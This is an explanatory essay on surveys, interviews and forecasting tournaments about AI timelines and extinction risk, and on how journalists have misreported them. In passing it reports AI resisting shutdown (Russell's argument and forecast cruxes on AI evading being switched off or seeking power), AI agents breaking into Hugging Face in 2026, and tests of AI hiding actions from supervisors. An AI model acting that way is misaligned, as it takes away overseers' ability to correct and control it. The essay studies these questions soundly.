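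AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* reports that Kruel interviewed 37 people, 20 of whom gave full numerical answers about dates. Their median year for a 50% chance of AI roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming was 2035. Even so, most interviewees seem to have found human extinction implausible. Asked for the probability, Pat Hayes answered, "Zero. The whole idea is ludicrous." Peter Gacs put it near 1%, and Pei Wang didn't think it made much sense to talk about a probability. Kruel had asked them to assume "badly done" AI, meaning self-modifying AI that nobody has proved safe, so their estimates of the overall risk should have been even lower.

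These answers fit the "soon and safe" row of the earlier grid much better than they fit the too-early view. But the 17 people who did not give a full set of dates may have expected AGI much later, and the number of people who ignored Kruel's email is unknown.

Hanson's informal poll suggested a very different date. Hanson, an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, asked people at a 2012 conference who had twenty years in the field how far AI had come towards human ability in that time. They said about 5% to 10% of the distance, which was also his own estimate. *AI Progress Estimate* lists further answers he collected until 2017 from experts he met at workshops, conferences and private events. Melanie Mitchell said 5% for analogical reasoning, Claire Cardie said 20% for natural language processing, and Wendy Hall said less than 1% for computer-assisted training. Boi Faltings said that AI had already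 passed human ability at constraint satisfaction twenty years earlier.

If a field covers 10% of the distance in 20 years and keeps going at the same speed, the other 90% will take 180 years. If it covers only 5%, the rest will take 380 years. Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away. Kruel's interviewees, answering at about the same time, had implied it was a little over twenty years away.

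Results from the 2016 AI Impacts survey, which included Hanson's question, help to explain the gap. Responses from everyone who answered it implied human-level AI by 2056, but those from people with at least 20 years in their subfield implied 2162, according to AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI*. Hanson had asked only people with that much experience. His calculation also assumes steady progress, while 67% of the survey's respondents thought progress was accelerating. AI Impacts' *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* suggests that the gap may also exist because researchers expect a few fast-moving subfields to produce human-level AI even if the rest progress slowly.

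Hanson didn't ask those experts about danger. In his answer to Return, though, he said when it would be time to worry about AI displacing humans, which people who think it is too early to worry rarely do. He would wait until AI earns a large share of what the world pays for work, and he said that share was very low and rising very slowly. But he also expects the economy to double every few months once human-level AI is cheap. If he is right about that, the warning might leave little time for research.

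### Gates's 97 conversations

Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, ran the most careful of these informal inquiries, interviewing 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in February and March 2022. Gates chose 92 from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021 and found the other five through recommendations. Gates (2022) explained in a talk that June that the first email didn't mention risks from advanced AI, so people worried about AI had no special reason to reply. The group was largely male, with a median age of about 30.

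Gates asked when AI might be able to do all current human jobs, including a chief executive's, and then presented two arguments. One, about alignment, was essentially Russell's point about wrong objectives. The other, about instrumental incentives, was Russell's point that a machine has a reason to stop people from switching it off.

| Argument | People who responded | Accepted it at some point | Rejected it at some point |
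|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 95 | 55 | 58 |
| Instrumental incentives | 91 | 55 | 51 |

Of 95 people, 55 accepted the alignment argument at some point and 58 rejected it, so at least 18 did both in a single conversation. At least 15 did the same with the instrumental incentives argument. The usual way of counting treats anyone who ever accepted an argument as accepting it, which gives 58% for alignment and 60% for instrumental incentives. Treating anyone who ever rejected an argument as rejecting it would lower those shares to at most 39% and 44%. Many interviewees were thinking aloud about an unfamiliar idea. Only 41% had heard of AI alignment, although 76% had heard of AI safety.

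They were just as unsettled about dates. Three quarters said at some point that AGI would eventually arrive, and 30 people said at some point that it never would. Nine of those 30 also estimated when it might arrive.

The most common objections to the two arguments concerned danger rather than timing. Interviewees expected developers to solve alignment in the normal course of their work, to test systems before using them, or to avoid writing such a bad objective. Some pointed out that humans aren't perfectly aligned with one another either. The most common objections to the second argument were that developers would design the system differently or that people and other AIs would supervise it. Seventeen interviewees considered misuse a bigger problem, and 11 thought other large-scale risks to humanity were worse. Russia invaded Ukraine during the interviews, which may have influenced some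 answers.

Some interviewees gave the main reason for thinking it is too early to act, which is that nobody can predict how future systems will fail until those systems are closer. Seven said they would need to know what kind of AGI people were building. Gates found this reasonable for anyone who expects AGI in 300 years, since a researcher worrying about alignment in the 1950s could hardly have made much progress without knowing about deep learning. But Gates also saw a case for expecting AGI within 10 to 40 years and wanted more people working on the problem now.

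In the interviews, people who thought AGI would never arrive were less likely to accept the alignment argument. Among those who gave a date, people who expected AGI within 50 years and people who expected it in more than 200 years both accepted the argument more often than those in between. The groups were small, so this pattern may be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that people who expect AGI later are simply less concerned.

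Expected AGI dates were more closely related to whether people would work on alignment themselves. The further off they expected AGI to be, the less interested they were. Among the 50 people with an answer to both questions, just over two thirds said they wouldn't work on alignment, both among those who accepted the alignment argument and among those who didn't. This comparison is unreliable because Gates often skipped the question about working on alignment with people who had rejected the arguments. Some people said no because they had other skills or research plans, so they may still have wanted somebody else to do the work.

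Five or six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the participants, and 82 replied. Of these, 42 (51%) reported a lasting effect on their beliefs and 12 (15%) had done something new in their work as a result. Gates notes in *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* that none of the 12 had said in the interview that they would be interested in alignment research. The question about beliefs didn't specify a direction, so a sceptic who came away more confident could also have answered yes.

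Gates often argued back during the interviews, which may be why they had such an effect. The arguing also makes the interviews a poor measure of what researchers believed beforehand. They are better evidence of how researchers respond when someone presents the case for concern and answers their first objections.

The June talk shows how much an informal poll can exaggerate agreement. Gates asked the audience the same questions, and they typed their answers into a chat. Almost every answer Gates read out agreed with the argument from instrumental incentives, which about 40% of the interviewed researchers had never accepted. The audience had chosen to attend, had just heard more than twenty minutes of arguments for concern, and could probably see one another's answers.

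### Disagreement among safety specialists

Nearly all specialists in AI safety think the danger is real, but they disagree about what form it would take. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 of them between March 2023 and February 2024 and found more opposition to the field's standard views than expected. Seven accepted, to some degree, the usual story in which a misaligned AI takes over, and two explicitly disagreed with it. Some were more concerned about instability, extreme inequality or a gradual loss of human power as institutions collapse. The interviewees also disagreed about what mistakes their field had made, and some thought campaigning for a pause was one.

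Seven expected the first human-level AI to resemble today's language models, and four expected something quite different. One of the four, Daniel Filan, who works on safety, made a version of LeCun's point about jets. He recalled that many people had once expected human-level AI to look like the Go program AlphaGo, because that was the exciting breakthrough of the time. Two of the seven argued that researchers should concentrate on language models regardless of how likely they are to lead to human-level AI, because people can study them now and can't study a future design.

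The counts don't add up to 17 because not every subject came up in every interview. McLean also chose people partly for the diversity of their opinions, which made disagreement easier to find, and nobody from MIRI was available. The interviews therefore show that safety specialists disagree about important questions, but they can't be used to estimate how many dissent from the standard views.

### What a count of signatures means

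A public statement records only the views of people who agree with it. The many eminent AI researchers who signed the one-sentence statement of 2023 showed that concern about extinction was not limited to outsiders. But the statement gave no date or probability, so someone who expects AGI in 2080 and puts the risk at 2% could have signed it.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a much stronger statement, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support for it. Hinton and Bengio signed both statements, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed only the first. That doesn't show they had become less worried, because a person can fear extinction and still oppose a ban. Members of the public could also sign the second statement, so its number of signatures isn't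 a count of experts.

Even a list of signatories made up entirely of experts can't show what share of experts agree. Suppose an organiser sent a statement to all 18,459 authors on AI Impacts' 2023 list. It would get about 920 signatures if 5% of them supported it and every supporter signed, or if 50% supported it and only one supporter in ten signed.

Bengio has proposed a more informative exercise on his website, inviting AI and policy experts to consider a series of better-defined events that could together lead to a catastrophe, instead of estimating the final probability directly. The results would still depend on who took part, but unlike signatures on a public statement, they could show where people's reasoning diverges.

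### What laboratory staff said in the autumn of 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic. He had spent three years doing research there and at OpenAI, and wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and that two current Anthropic employees replied in agreement. Of this response, only the two replies show what his colleagues thought. Coxon also said that some people working on AI believed it could threaten human life by the end of the decade, but "some" could mean a handful or thousands.

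Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, reports that Hubinger considered the risk from current models low and describes the 10% as applying if there are no proper safeguards. A 10% risk without proper safeguards would mean an overall risk of 5% if there were an even chance of having them and they removed the risk entirely.

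In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, the software engineer Jake Gold objected that when an alignment lead like Hubinger gives a figure, people assume it is an expert estimate, although no established field has a record of predicting existential catastrophes. The figure is still direct evidence of what Hubinger believes, and opinion polls are only meant to measure beliefs.

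Later that month Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance that AI could lead to human extinction at 10% or more and called it "ridiculously high". *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, describes the series of videos by current and former laboratory researchers in which he spoke. Nanda and Hubinger both gave a minimum, so either might believe the chance is 15% or 50%, and averaging their figures would be meaningless.

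The non-profit Palisade Research collected the videos to help people who are worried about AI reach the public, so it had little reason to look for researchers who aren't. But worried employees may also feel pressure to keep quiet. Participants said the laboratories celebrated people who built new models more than people who urged caution, and many staff own shares in their companies. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so the videos could make concern look more or less common than it is.

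*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios in November, reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. The report drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. That is far better evidence than one resignation, because so many sources are unlikely to have invented the same dispute. But they were describing a debate, and neither the number of sources nor the word "many" shows what share of the staff held this view. A person can also think a model is unsafe to release because criminals would misuse it, without expecting it to cause human extinction.

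The writer Jasmine Sun has asked researchers at AI laboratories about their beliefs more systematically, in hour-long, off-the-record conversations with both friends and strangers. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sun said almost all of them expected AI to displace huge numbers of workers within a few years. When Sun asked what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old, most had no idea. Sun also called a 10% chance of AI killing everybody "not an uncommon belief" among researchers at the laboratories. The researchers could speak more freely than in public, but readers can't check what they said or how many said it.

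Sun also reports why so many worried people stay in their jobs. The more common reason was that AI could end disease and make everyone richer if it goes well. Others thought somebody would build it anyway, so they might as well try to make it safer and get some of the money. Working at an AI company is therefore poor evidence that a person thinks AI is safe.

A smaller group doesn't much mind whether humans stay in control. At one conference, a man told Sun he was more worried about a future in which "the monkeys", meaning people, "are still running the show". Someone like him could expect AI to take over and still say in a survey that the outcome would be good.

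## Why experts disagree, and whose forecasts have held up

People may disagree about the danger of AI because they expect AGI at different times, have different ideas of what it would do, or trust different kinds of evidence. In spring 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out which of these matters most. For eight weeks, 11 people who feared an AI catastrophe argued with 11 who thought one very unlikely. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the results, and the journal Risk Analysis later published a version as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

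### Eight weeks of argument

In this method, called adversarial collaboration, opponents work together to find evidence that would change their minds. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two subject experts. In an earlier tournament, all of them had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction by 2100. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended some of them.

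Participants debated in an online forum. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with an opponent, and the two had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

They then barely changed their forecasts. The median sceptic's probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to growing government and public attention to AI risk, not to their opponents' arguments.

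The definition was narrower than the one in the AI Impacts surveys. It covered extinction, or a collapse that leaves fewer than a million people alive or almost no world economy for at least a million years. A future in which billions of people live permanently under the control of machines would not count, so the 0.12% figure may understate how much some of the sceptics fear AI. One of them wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

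When Rosenberg and colleagues asked the two groups for the best arguments on each side, their lists were very similar, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. But the organisers had picked people who disagreed strongly, and the sceptics had already kept their low estimates through one tournament designed to encourage persuasion. The study therefore shows that some well-informed people still disagree strongly after hearing each other's arguments, but it doesn't show that argument never changes anyone's mind.

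### A later takeover more than a later AGI

The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI will exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. Disagreement about whether such AI will arrive by 2100 therefore explains almost none of the gap between the two groups' estimates of catastrophe. Dividing each group's estimate of catastrophe by these figures gives a rough idea of how dangerous they think such AI would be this century: 0.13% for the sceptics (0.12/0.90) and 23% for the concerned group (20/0.88).

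The concerned group gave a median date of 2045 for AI displacing humans as the main force that determines the future, while the sceptics gave 2450. Sceptics expected that people would still have to do some important tasks for a long time and that robots would lag behind software. They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI this century but not use it widely, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

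The groups' views were closer when they considered a longer period and a wider range of disasters. The next table covers extinction, AI killing half the population, and a severe fall in human well-being.

| When AI first causes one of these outcomes | Concerned (median) | Sceptics (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

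(The rows don't add up to the totals because each figure is a separate median.)

Much of the dispute is therefore about when AI will become powerful enough to do such harm. The groups also disagreed about whether advanced AI is likely to develop goals that lead it to kill people, and they put the probability that AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100 at 12% and 0.02%. Many participants acknowledged that nobody can forecast usefully about the year 3023.

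### Which outcome needs the long chain of events

Some of the disagreement had little to do with AI. The sceptics tended to think that the world changes slowly and that extinction would require many separate things to go wrong, while the concerned group tended to think that survival would require many things to go right. One participant called these ways of reasoning "default-success" and "default-failure".

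Suppose four independent events each have a 50% chance. The chance that all four happen is about 6% (0.5⁴). The risk of extinction is then about 6% if humanity dies out only when all four happen, but about 94% if humanity survives only when all four happen. Two people can agree on every probability and still get opposite answers because they disagree about which outcome requires all four events.

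Each side supported its starting point with a historical comparison. The sceptics pointed to earlier fears about technology that came to nothing, such as the Y2K computer bug. The concerned group pointed to the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted to see AI do something dangerous before being convinced.

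The groups also trusted different people. The concerned group's median estimate would fall from 25% to 6% if at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Christiano, Soares and Nanda, said their own estimates had halved by 2030. The same news would not change the median sceptic's estimate. The sceptics would move most if superforecasters changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is less about loyalty than about evidence, since people assume that someone whose reasoning they trust had a good reason to change their mind.

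### What the two sides expected by 2030

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their estimates of the risk. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas and made forecasts on the most promising. Their expectations for the years to 2030 matched on some questions and were far apart on others.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned (median) | Sceptics (median) |
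|---|---|---|
| Evaluators conclude that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade being switched off | 25% | 1% |
| Developers try to disable or destroy an expensive AI after it seeks power | 30% | 5% |
| The US government requires tests before AI systems are deployed | 80% | 10% |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 10% | 20% |
| Experts chosen by the concerned side accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% |

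The first question was the best crux, but its answer was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents. One such pair, under the aliases Yael and Blake, put the risk at 22.9% and 0.2%. If evaluators found these abilities, Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5% and Blake's would hardly change, widening the gap. If evaluators found nothing by the end of 2030, Yael's would fall to 19.4%. The expected narrowing comes mostly from the concerned side lowering its estimates after years without bad news.

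Most of the cruxes are still open, because none can resolve as "no" before the end of 2030. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, but this doesn't settle the first question, which requires evaluators to conclude that AI has all three abilities. It comes closer to settling the second, which lists autonomous hacking as an example of power-seeking, but a "yes" also requires that OpenAI tried to disable or destroy the system afterwards. The concerned group considered a "yes" on the second question six times as likely as the sceptics did, so that result would be evidence for their view of the near future.

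The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 probably resolves the mathematics question as "yes", unless the detailed conditions exclude work with a human mathematician. Both groups thought this unlikely, but the sceptics' forecast was closer. Even such a large advance in AI's abilities may barely change either side's view of the danger. In 2023 the median concerned participant put the risk at 20% if AI solved such problems and 23.75% if it didn't, while the median sceptic put it at 0.12% and 0.10%.

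The participants didn't even agree on what some events would mean. Ten of the 22 thought that a year of more than 15% world economic growth by 2070 would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely, and four saw no difference. Some took such growth as a sign of dangerously powerful AI, and others as a sign that people had learned to control it.

These conditional estimates are unstable. The concerned group estimated the risk if AI caused two increasingly deadly incidents by 2030. Their median was 37% when they spent about ten minutes on each answer, and 17% when they spent about an hour on a version of the same question. Participants also seldom expected new AI policies to change their estimates much, but several lowered their estimates during the project because of policy.

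### Does ignorance lower concern, or concern lead to study?

People outside such a selected group may disagree for simpler reasons. Field found that his 111 respondents' beliefs formed two clusters. People in the first cluster see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to believe that future AI will have no goals of its own, people can always switch it off, and the catastrophic risks are overstated. They also tend to want AGI sooner. People in the second cluster see advanced AI as an agent that will develop drives for self-preservation and control.

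These clusters are tendencies rather than two separate camps. Overall, 43% of respondents agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, and 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about such risks, so some respondents almost certainly held both views.

Field also asked how well respondents knew the vocabulary of AI safety. About 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the name. It is safety researchers' name for the idea behind Russell's remark about fetching the coffee. Only 21% knew the term well or fairly well. (Field's abstract describes these 21% as the only ones who had heard of it, which exaggerates the ignorance.)

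Respondents who knew the safety terms tended to be more worried. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI that is more capable than people), 15% thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. But the correlation between knowing "instrumental convergence" and calling the risks overstated was only −0.23, so knowing the term accounted for about 5% of the variation in that belief (0.23²).

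Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. The cause could also run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. The correlation is also weak, and much of it could come from the ten or so safety researchers in the sample, who knew the terms best and worried most. Respondents may also know an idea without knowing the term for it, since 51% of them expected advanced AI to develop self-preservation drives.

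An experiment can separate these explanations better than a correlation can. Field randomly assigned respondents to read one of four short texts, including a passage by Russell and a news article that didn't mention extinction. None of the texts clearly changed respondents' opinions. That is some evidence against the ignorance explanation, but each text took less than five minutes to read, and only 87 people got past this part of the survey.

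The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration read and argued for much longer and changed their views just as little. But half of the researchers who answered Gates's follow-up reported a lasting effect on their beliefs, and many of those interviewees had been new to the subject. Ignorance probably explains some people's lack of concern, but it can't explain why people who know the arguments well still disagree by a factor of more than 100.

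### A tournament from before ChatGPT

If argument can't settle the matter, accurate past forecasts might show whom to trust. In the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts between June and October 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

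By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for gifted school students. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across the Olympiad and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%.

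The experts' probability was roughly two to four times as high for each of the four outcomes. If the outcomes were independent, multiplying those ratios would give odds of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI progress. But all four improved because language models improved, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four, and together they support the experts' view much less strongly than 65 to 1.

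Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology, and the experts were further off. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost about $7.50. Experts in both fields expected faster progress than superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

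Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes no change and one that extends the current trend. This is weaker evidence of poor forecasting than it may seem, because many questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities. Combining forecasts improved accuracy considerably, with the median forecast about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's.

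### Forecasts for 2025

People who follow AI closely did better over a single year. Epoch AI analysed forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people, most of whom had found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter and social media posts. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would have an extremely bad outcome. They were much more worried than AI researchers in general.

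| What they forecast for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research tasks (RE-Bench; a skilled human scores 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Fixing faults in software (SWE-bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Using a computer (OSWorld) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybersecurity contests (Cybench) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
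| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasters were close on most of the benchmarks but worse on developments outside the laboratory, where they underestimated revenue by almost half and overestimated public concern roughly threefold. Part of the revenue error came from an out-of-date starting figure. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from medium to high, which it did.

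This success doesn't support short timelines over long ones. Forecasters who expected HLMI after 2030 did slightly better than those who expected it sooner, though the difference could be due to chance. Epoch AI points out that someone can predict rapidly rising scores and still expect AGI to be decades away if they think benchmarks measure little of what AGI requires. Erdil used to hold roughly this view.

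### Two forecasts that events overtook

The experts on LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel, greatly underestimated how quickly AI would improve at programming. Between November 20 and December 20, 2025, they forecast the best AI score on the hard problems in the LiveCodeBench Pro benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

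According to a reader's comment on the institute's post, the set had only 15 problems, so 33% is five problems and 14% is about two. A few lucky solutions could explain much of the miss. Panellists also disagreed widely, and a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030.

A few months earlier, the panel had forecast when AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. These are seven famous math problems, and people had solved only one since the prize began in 2000. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), which 277 experts answered between August 18 and September 15, the median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. One of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved with AI about 14 months after the survey closed.

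One event can't show that a 10% forecast was wrong, because things with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. We can learn more from the panellists' reasons. Many of those who gave low probabilities thought such problems needed deep conceptual breakthroughs that language models couldn't make, and some thought AI would need an entirely new architecture. The proof is strong evidence against one mathematician's view that current AI did not seem able to do "this sort of creative mathematical work at all".

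Other forecasts were low because of the prize rules, which require at least two years between publication and an award. Some panellists therefore thought the 2027 and 2030 deadlines nearly impossible to meet, however good AI became. They may have been right about the prize and still have expected AI to do the mathematics soon.

### What the record says about distance and danger

In most of these misses, AI advanced faster than the typical forecaster expected. People who think safety work is premature because AGI is far off should therefore be less sure of their dates. If they are wrong, they might not notice until the work they postponed is already needed.

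The record is weaker evidence than a list of misses suggests. A forecast for 2030 can turn out to be too slow as early as 2026, but it can't turn out to be too fast until 2030, so early results contain too many underestimates. This bias doesn't affect the one-year forecasts for 2025, which included an overestimate on software faults. Nearly all the surprises also came from mathematics, programming and other tasks whose answers are easy to check. They are little evidence about physical work or continual learning, which the case for a distant AGI now mostly depends on. In spring 2026, after the programming miss but before the Riemann proof, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts still gave a median year of 2050 for AGI.

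In the tournament, the correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-term risk was close to zero. So although the experts were less wrong about AI progress, the results don't support trusting their higher estimates of extinction risk over lower ones, or the reverse. Thirty-eight questions, many of them not about AI, may be too few to reveal a modest relationship.

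There is also a reason to expect little relationship between how accurately people forecast AI benchmarks and how likely they think a catastrophe is. Benchmark forecasts test beliefs about AI's abilities, but an estimate of catastrophe also depends on whether capable AI would develop dangerous goals, whether people would notice and whether they could stop it. The two sides of the adversarial collaboration gave almost the same probability of powerful AI by 2100 but differed more than a hundredfold on the risk, so both could forecast every benchmark correctly and still disagree just as much about the risk.

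The absence of a catastrophe so far is almost no evidence about which side is right. If a 20% risk by 2100 were spread evenly over the years from 2023, the chance of a catastrophe by the end of 2026 would be only about 1%. Someone who accepted that estimate would have been 99% sure of avoiding one until then, and a sceptic would have been almost 100% sure. Tests of whether AI systems resist being switched off, or hide what they are doing from their supervisors, are more relevant to the dispute than another mathematics score.

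## How accurately journalists can report the range of expert views

In September 2016 MIT Technology Review published an article by Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI, under the headline "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". Etzioni had asked experts only when they thought superintelligence would arrive. This is the clearest case of a poll about dates being presented as a poll about danger. Journalists have since made similar mistakes, some making experts look calmer than they are and others making them look more frightened.

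### A poll about dates under a headline about danger

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent Etzioni's poll to 193 of its fellows, who have long and significant records in the field, in March 2016, according to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*. Eighty (41%) answered. Etzioni defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He took the definition from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* had brought the case for concern to a wide audience.

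| When the fellows expected superintelligence | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In 10 to 25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni added the last two rows and reported that 92.5% of the fellows thought superintelligence was "beyond the foreseeable horizon". That horizon was March 2041, which is now less than 15 years away. A fellow who expected superintelligence in 2045 had to give the same answer as one who expected it in 3000. The news site BioEdge quoted one fellow's comment, "Centuries most likely. But not never". Fellows also couldn't give probabilities, so someone who saw a 40% chance of superintelligence by 2041 would probably have chosen "more than 25 years".

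Stuart Russell was one of the people who chose it. By Etzioni's reasoning, Russell didn't consider superintelligence a threat, although he had been warning about it for years. Russell and Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that Etzioni's logic would also require people to ignore climate change, and pointed out that Bostrom thought the experts in his surveys expected human-level AI too early. They also joked that the same answers could have produced the headline that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable.

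Etzioni could have known that not everyone worried about AI expected AGI soon. Two advocates of safety research had written in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) that they expected high-level machine intelligence later than AI scientists tend to. They wanted safety research to start because they thought the research would take several decades.

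Dafoe and Russell's evidence about danger was weaker than their criticism. They cited a poll of the 100 most cited AI researchers, in which more than half of those who answered saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". But only 29 people in that group responded, according to Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, so "more than half" may have been as few as 15 people. "On balance bad" also includes outcomes much milder than extinction. The figure is a good reason to doubt that few experts saw any threat, but it doesn't show that most feared a catastrophe. The title of Dafoe and Russell's reply mentioned only their own worry. AI Impacts cited it in 2019 under the title "Yes, the Experts Are Worried", which goes beyond what 29 responses can support.

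Etzioni responded in November 2016. He apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and wrote that he and his critics still disagreed on many details. He didn't explain how a question about dates could measure respondents' fear.

Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) quotes Etzioni's argument about danger, which was that the popular dystopian vision "equates intelligence with autonomy". But the fellows had not voted on that argument. *New article from Oren Etzioni* summarises his later article on warning signs that AGI is close, which include fully self-driving cars and AI doctors. Since he was looking for warning signs, he did not rule out that there would someday be something to warn about, so his own position may have been closer to the too-early view than his headline suggested.

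Karanam made a similar mistake on a question that wasn't about dates, by treating researchers' greatest worry about AI as if it were their only one.

### How three figures became slogans

In May 2015 the security company Sophos published a news item titled *1 in 5 experts believe artificial intelligence will pose an existential threat*. The "1 in 5" was rounded from 18% in Müller and Bostrom's poll, but that figure was an average probability, not a share of experts. Each expert had divided 100% among five possible effects of advanced AI on humanity. On average they gave 24% to "extremely good", 28% to "on balance good", 17% to "more or less neutral", 13% to "on balance bad" and 18% to "extremely bad", meaning an existential catastrophe.

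An average estimate of 18% can come from very different groups of experts. If they all gave 18%, they would all see a serious risk, but none would believe that AI will cause a catastrophe. The headline would be right if 18% of them were certain of a catastrophe and the rest were certain there would be none. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute made the opposite mistake when it reported a predicted share of votes as a probability.

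A more famous slogan is that half of AI researchers give a 10% chance of human extinction from AI. It comes from AI Impacts' 2022 survey, in which 162 people estimated the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their median answer was 10%, so at least 81 of them gave 10% or more.

In March 2023 the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the technology critics Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin wrote about the result in The New York Times. They kept the reference to disempowerment but attributed the view to half of the more than 700 people surveyed. In their talk *The A.I. Dilemma* that month, Harris and Raskin left out disempowerment and said that half of AI researchers believe there is a 10% or greater chance that humans will go extinct because they can't control AI. A few weeks later, Melanie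 Mitchell traced the claim back to the 162 answers.

The small sample is the slogan's least serious problem. AI Impacts chose at random who would see the question, so 162 people are enough to estimate the answers of all its respondents to within about eight percentage points. The result also held up in 2023, when 51% of a larger group answered the same question with at least 10%. A more serious problem is that the median answer to a similar question in the survey, about extinction from any AI advances, was only 5%. Anyone who quotes only the 10% has picked the more alarming of two answers, probably without knowing it. Leaving out disempowerment exaggerates the result further.

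The phrase "half of AI researchers" also leaves out the survey's 17% response rate. An accurate version would be too long for a slogan, but readers need most of the added detail: half of the machine-learning researchers who answered one question in a 2022 survey put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment through loss of control over AI at 10% or more.

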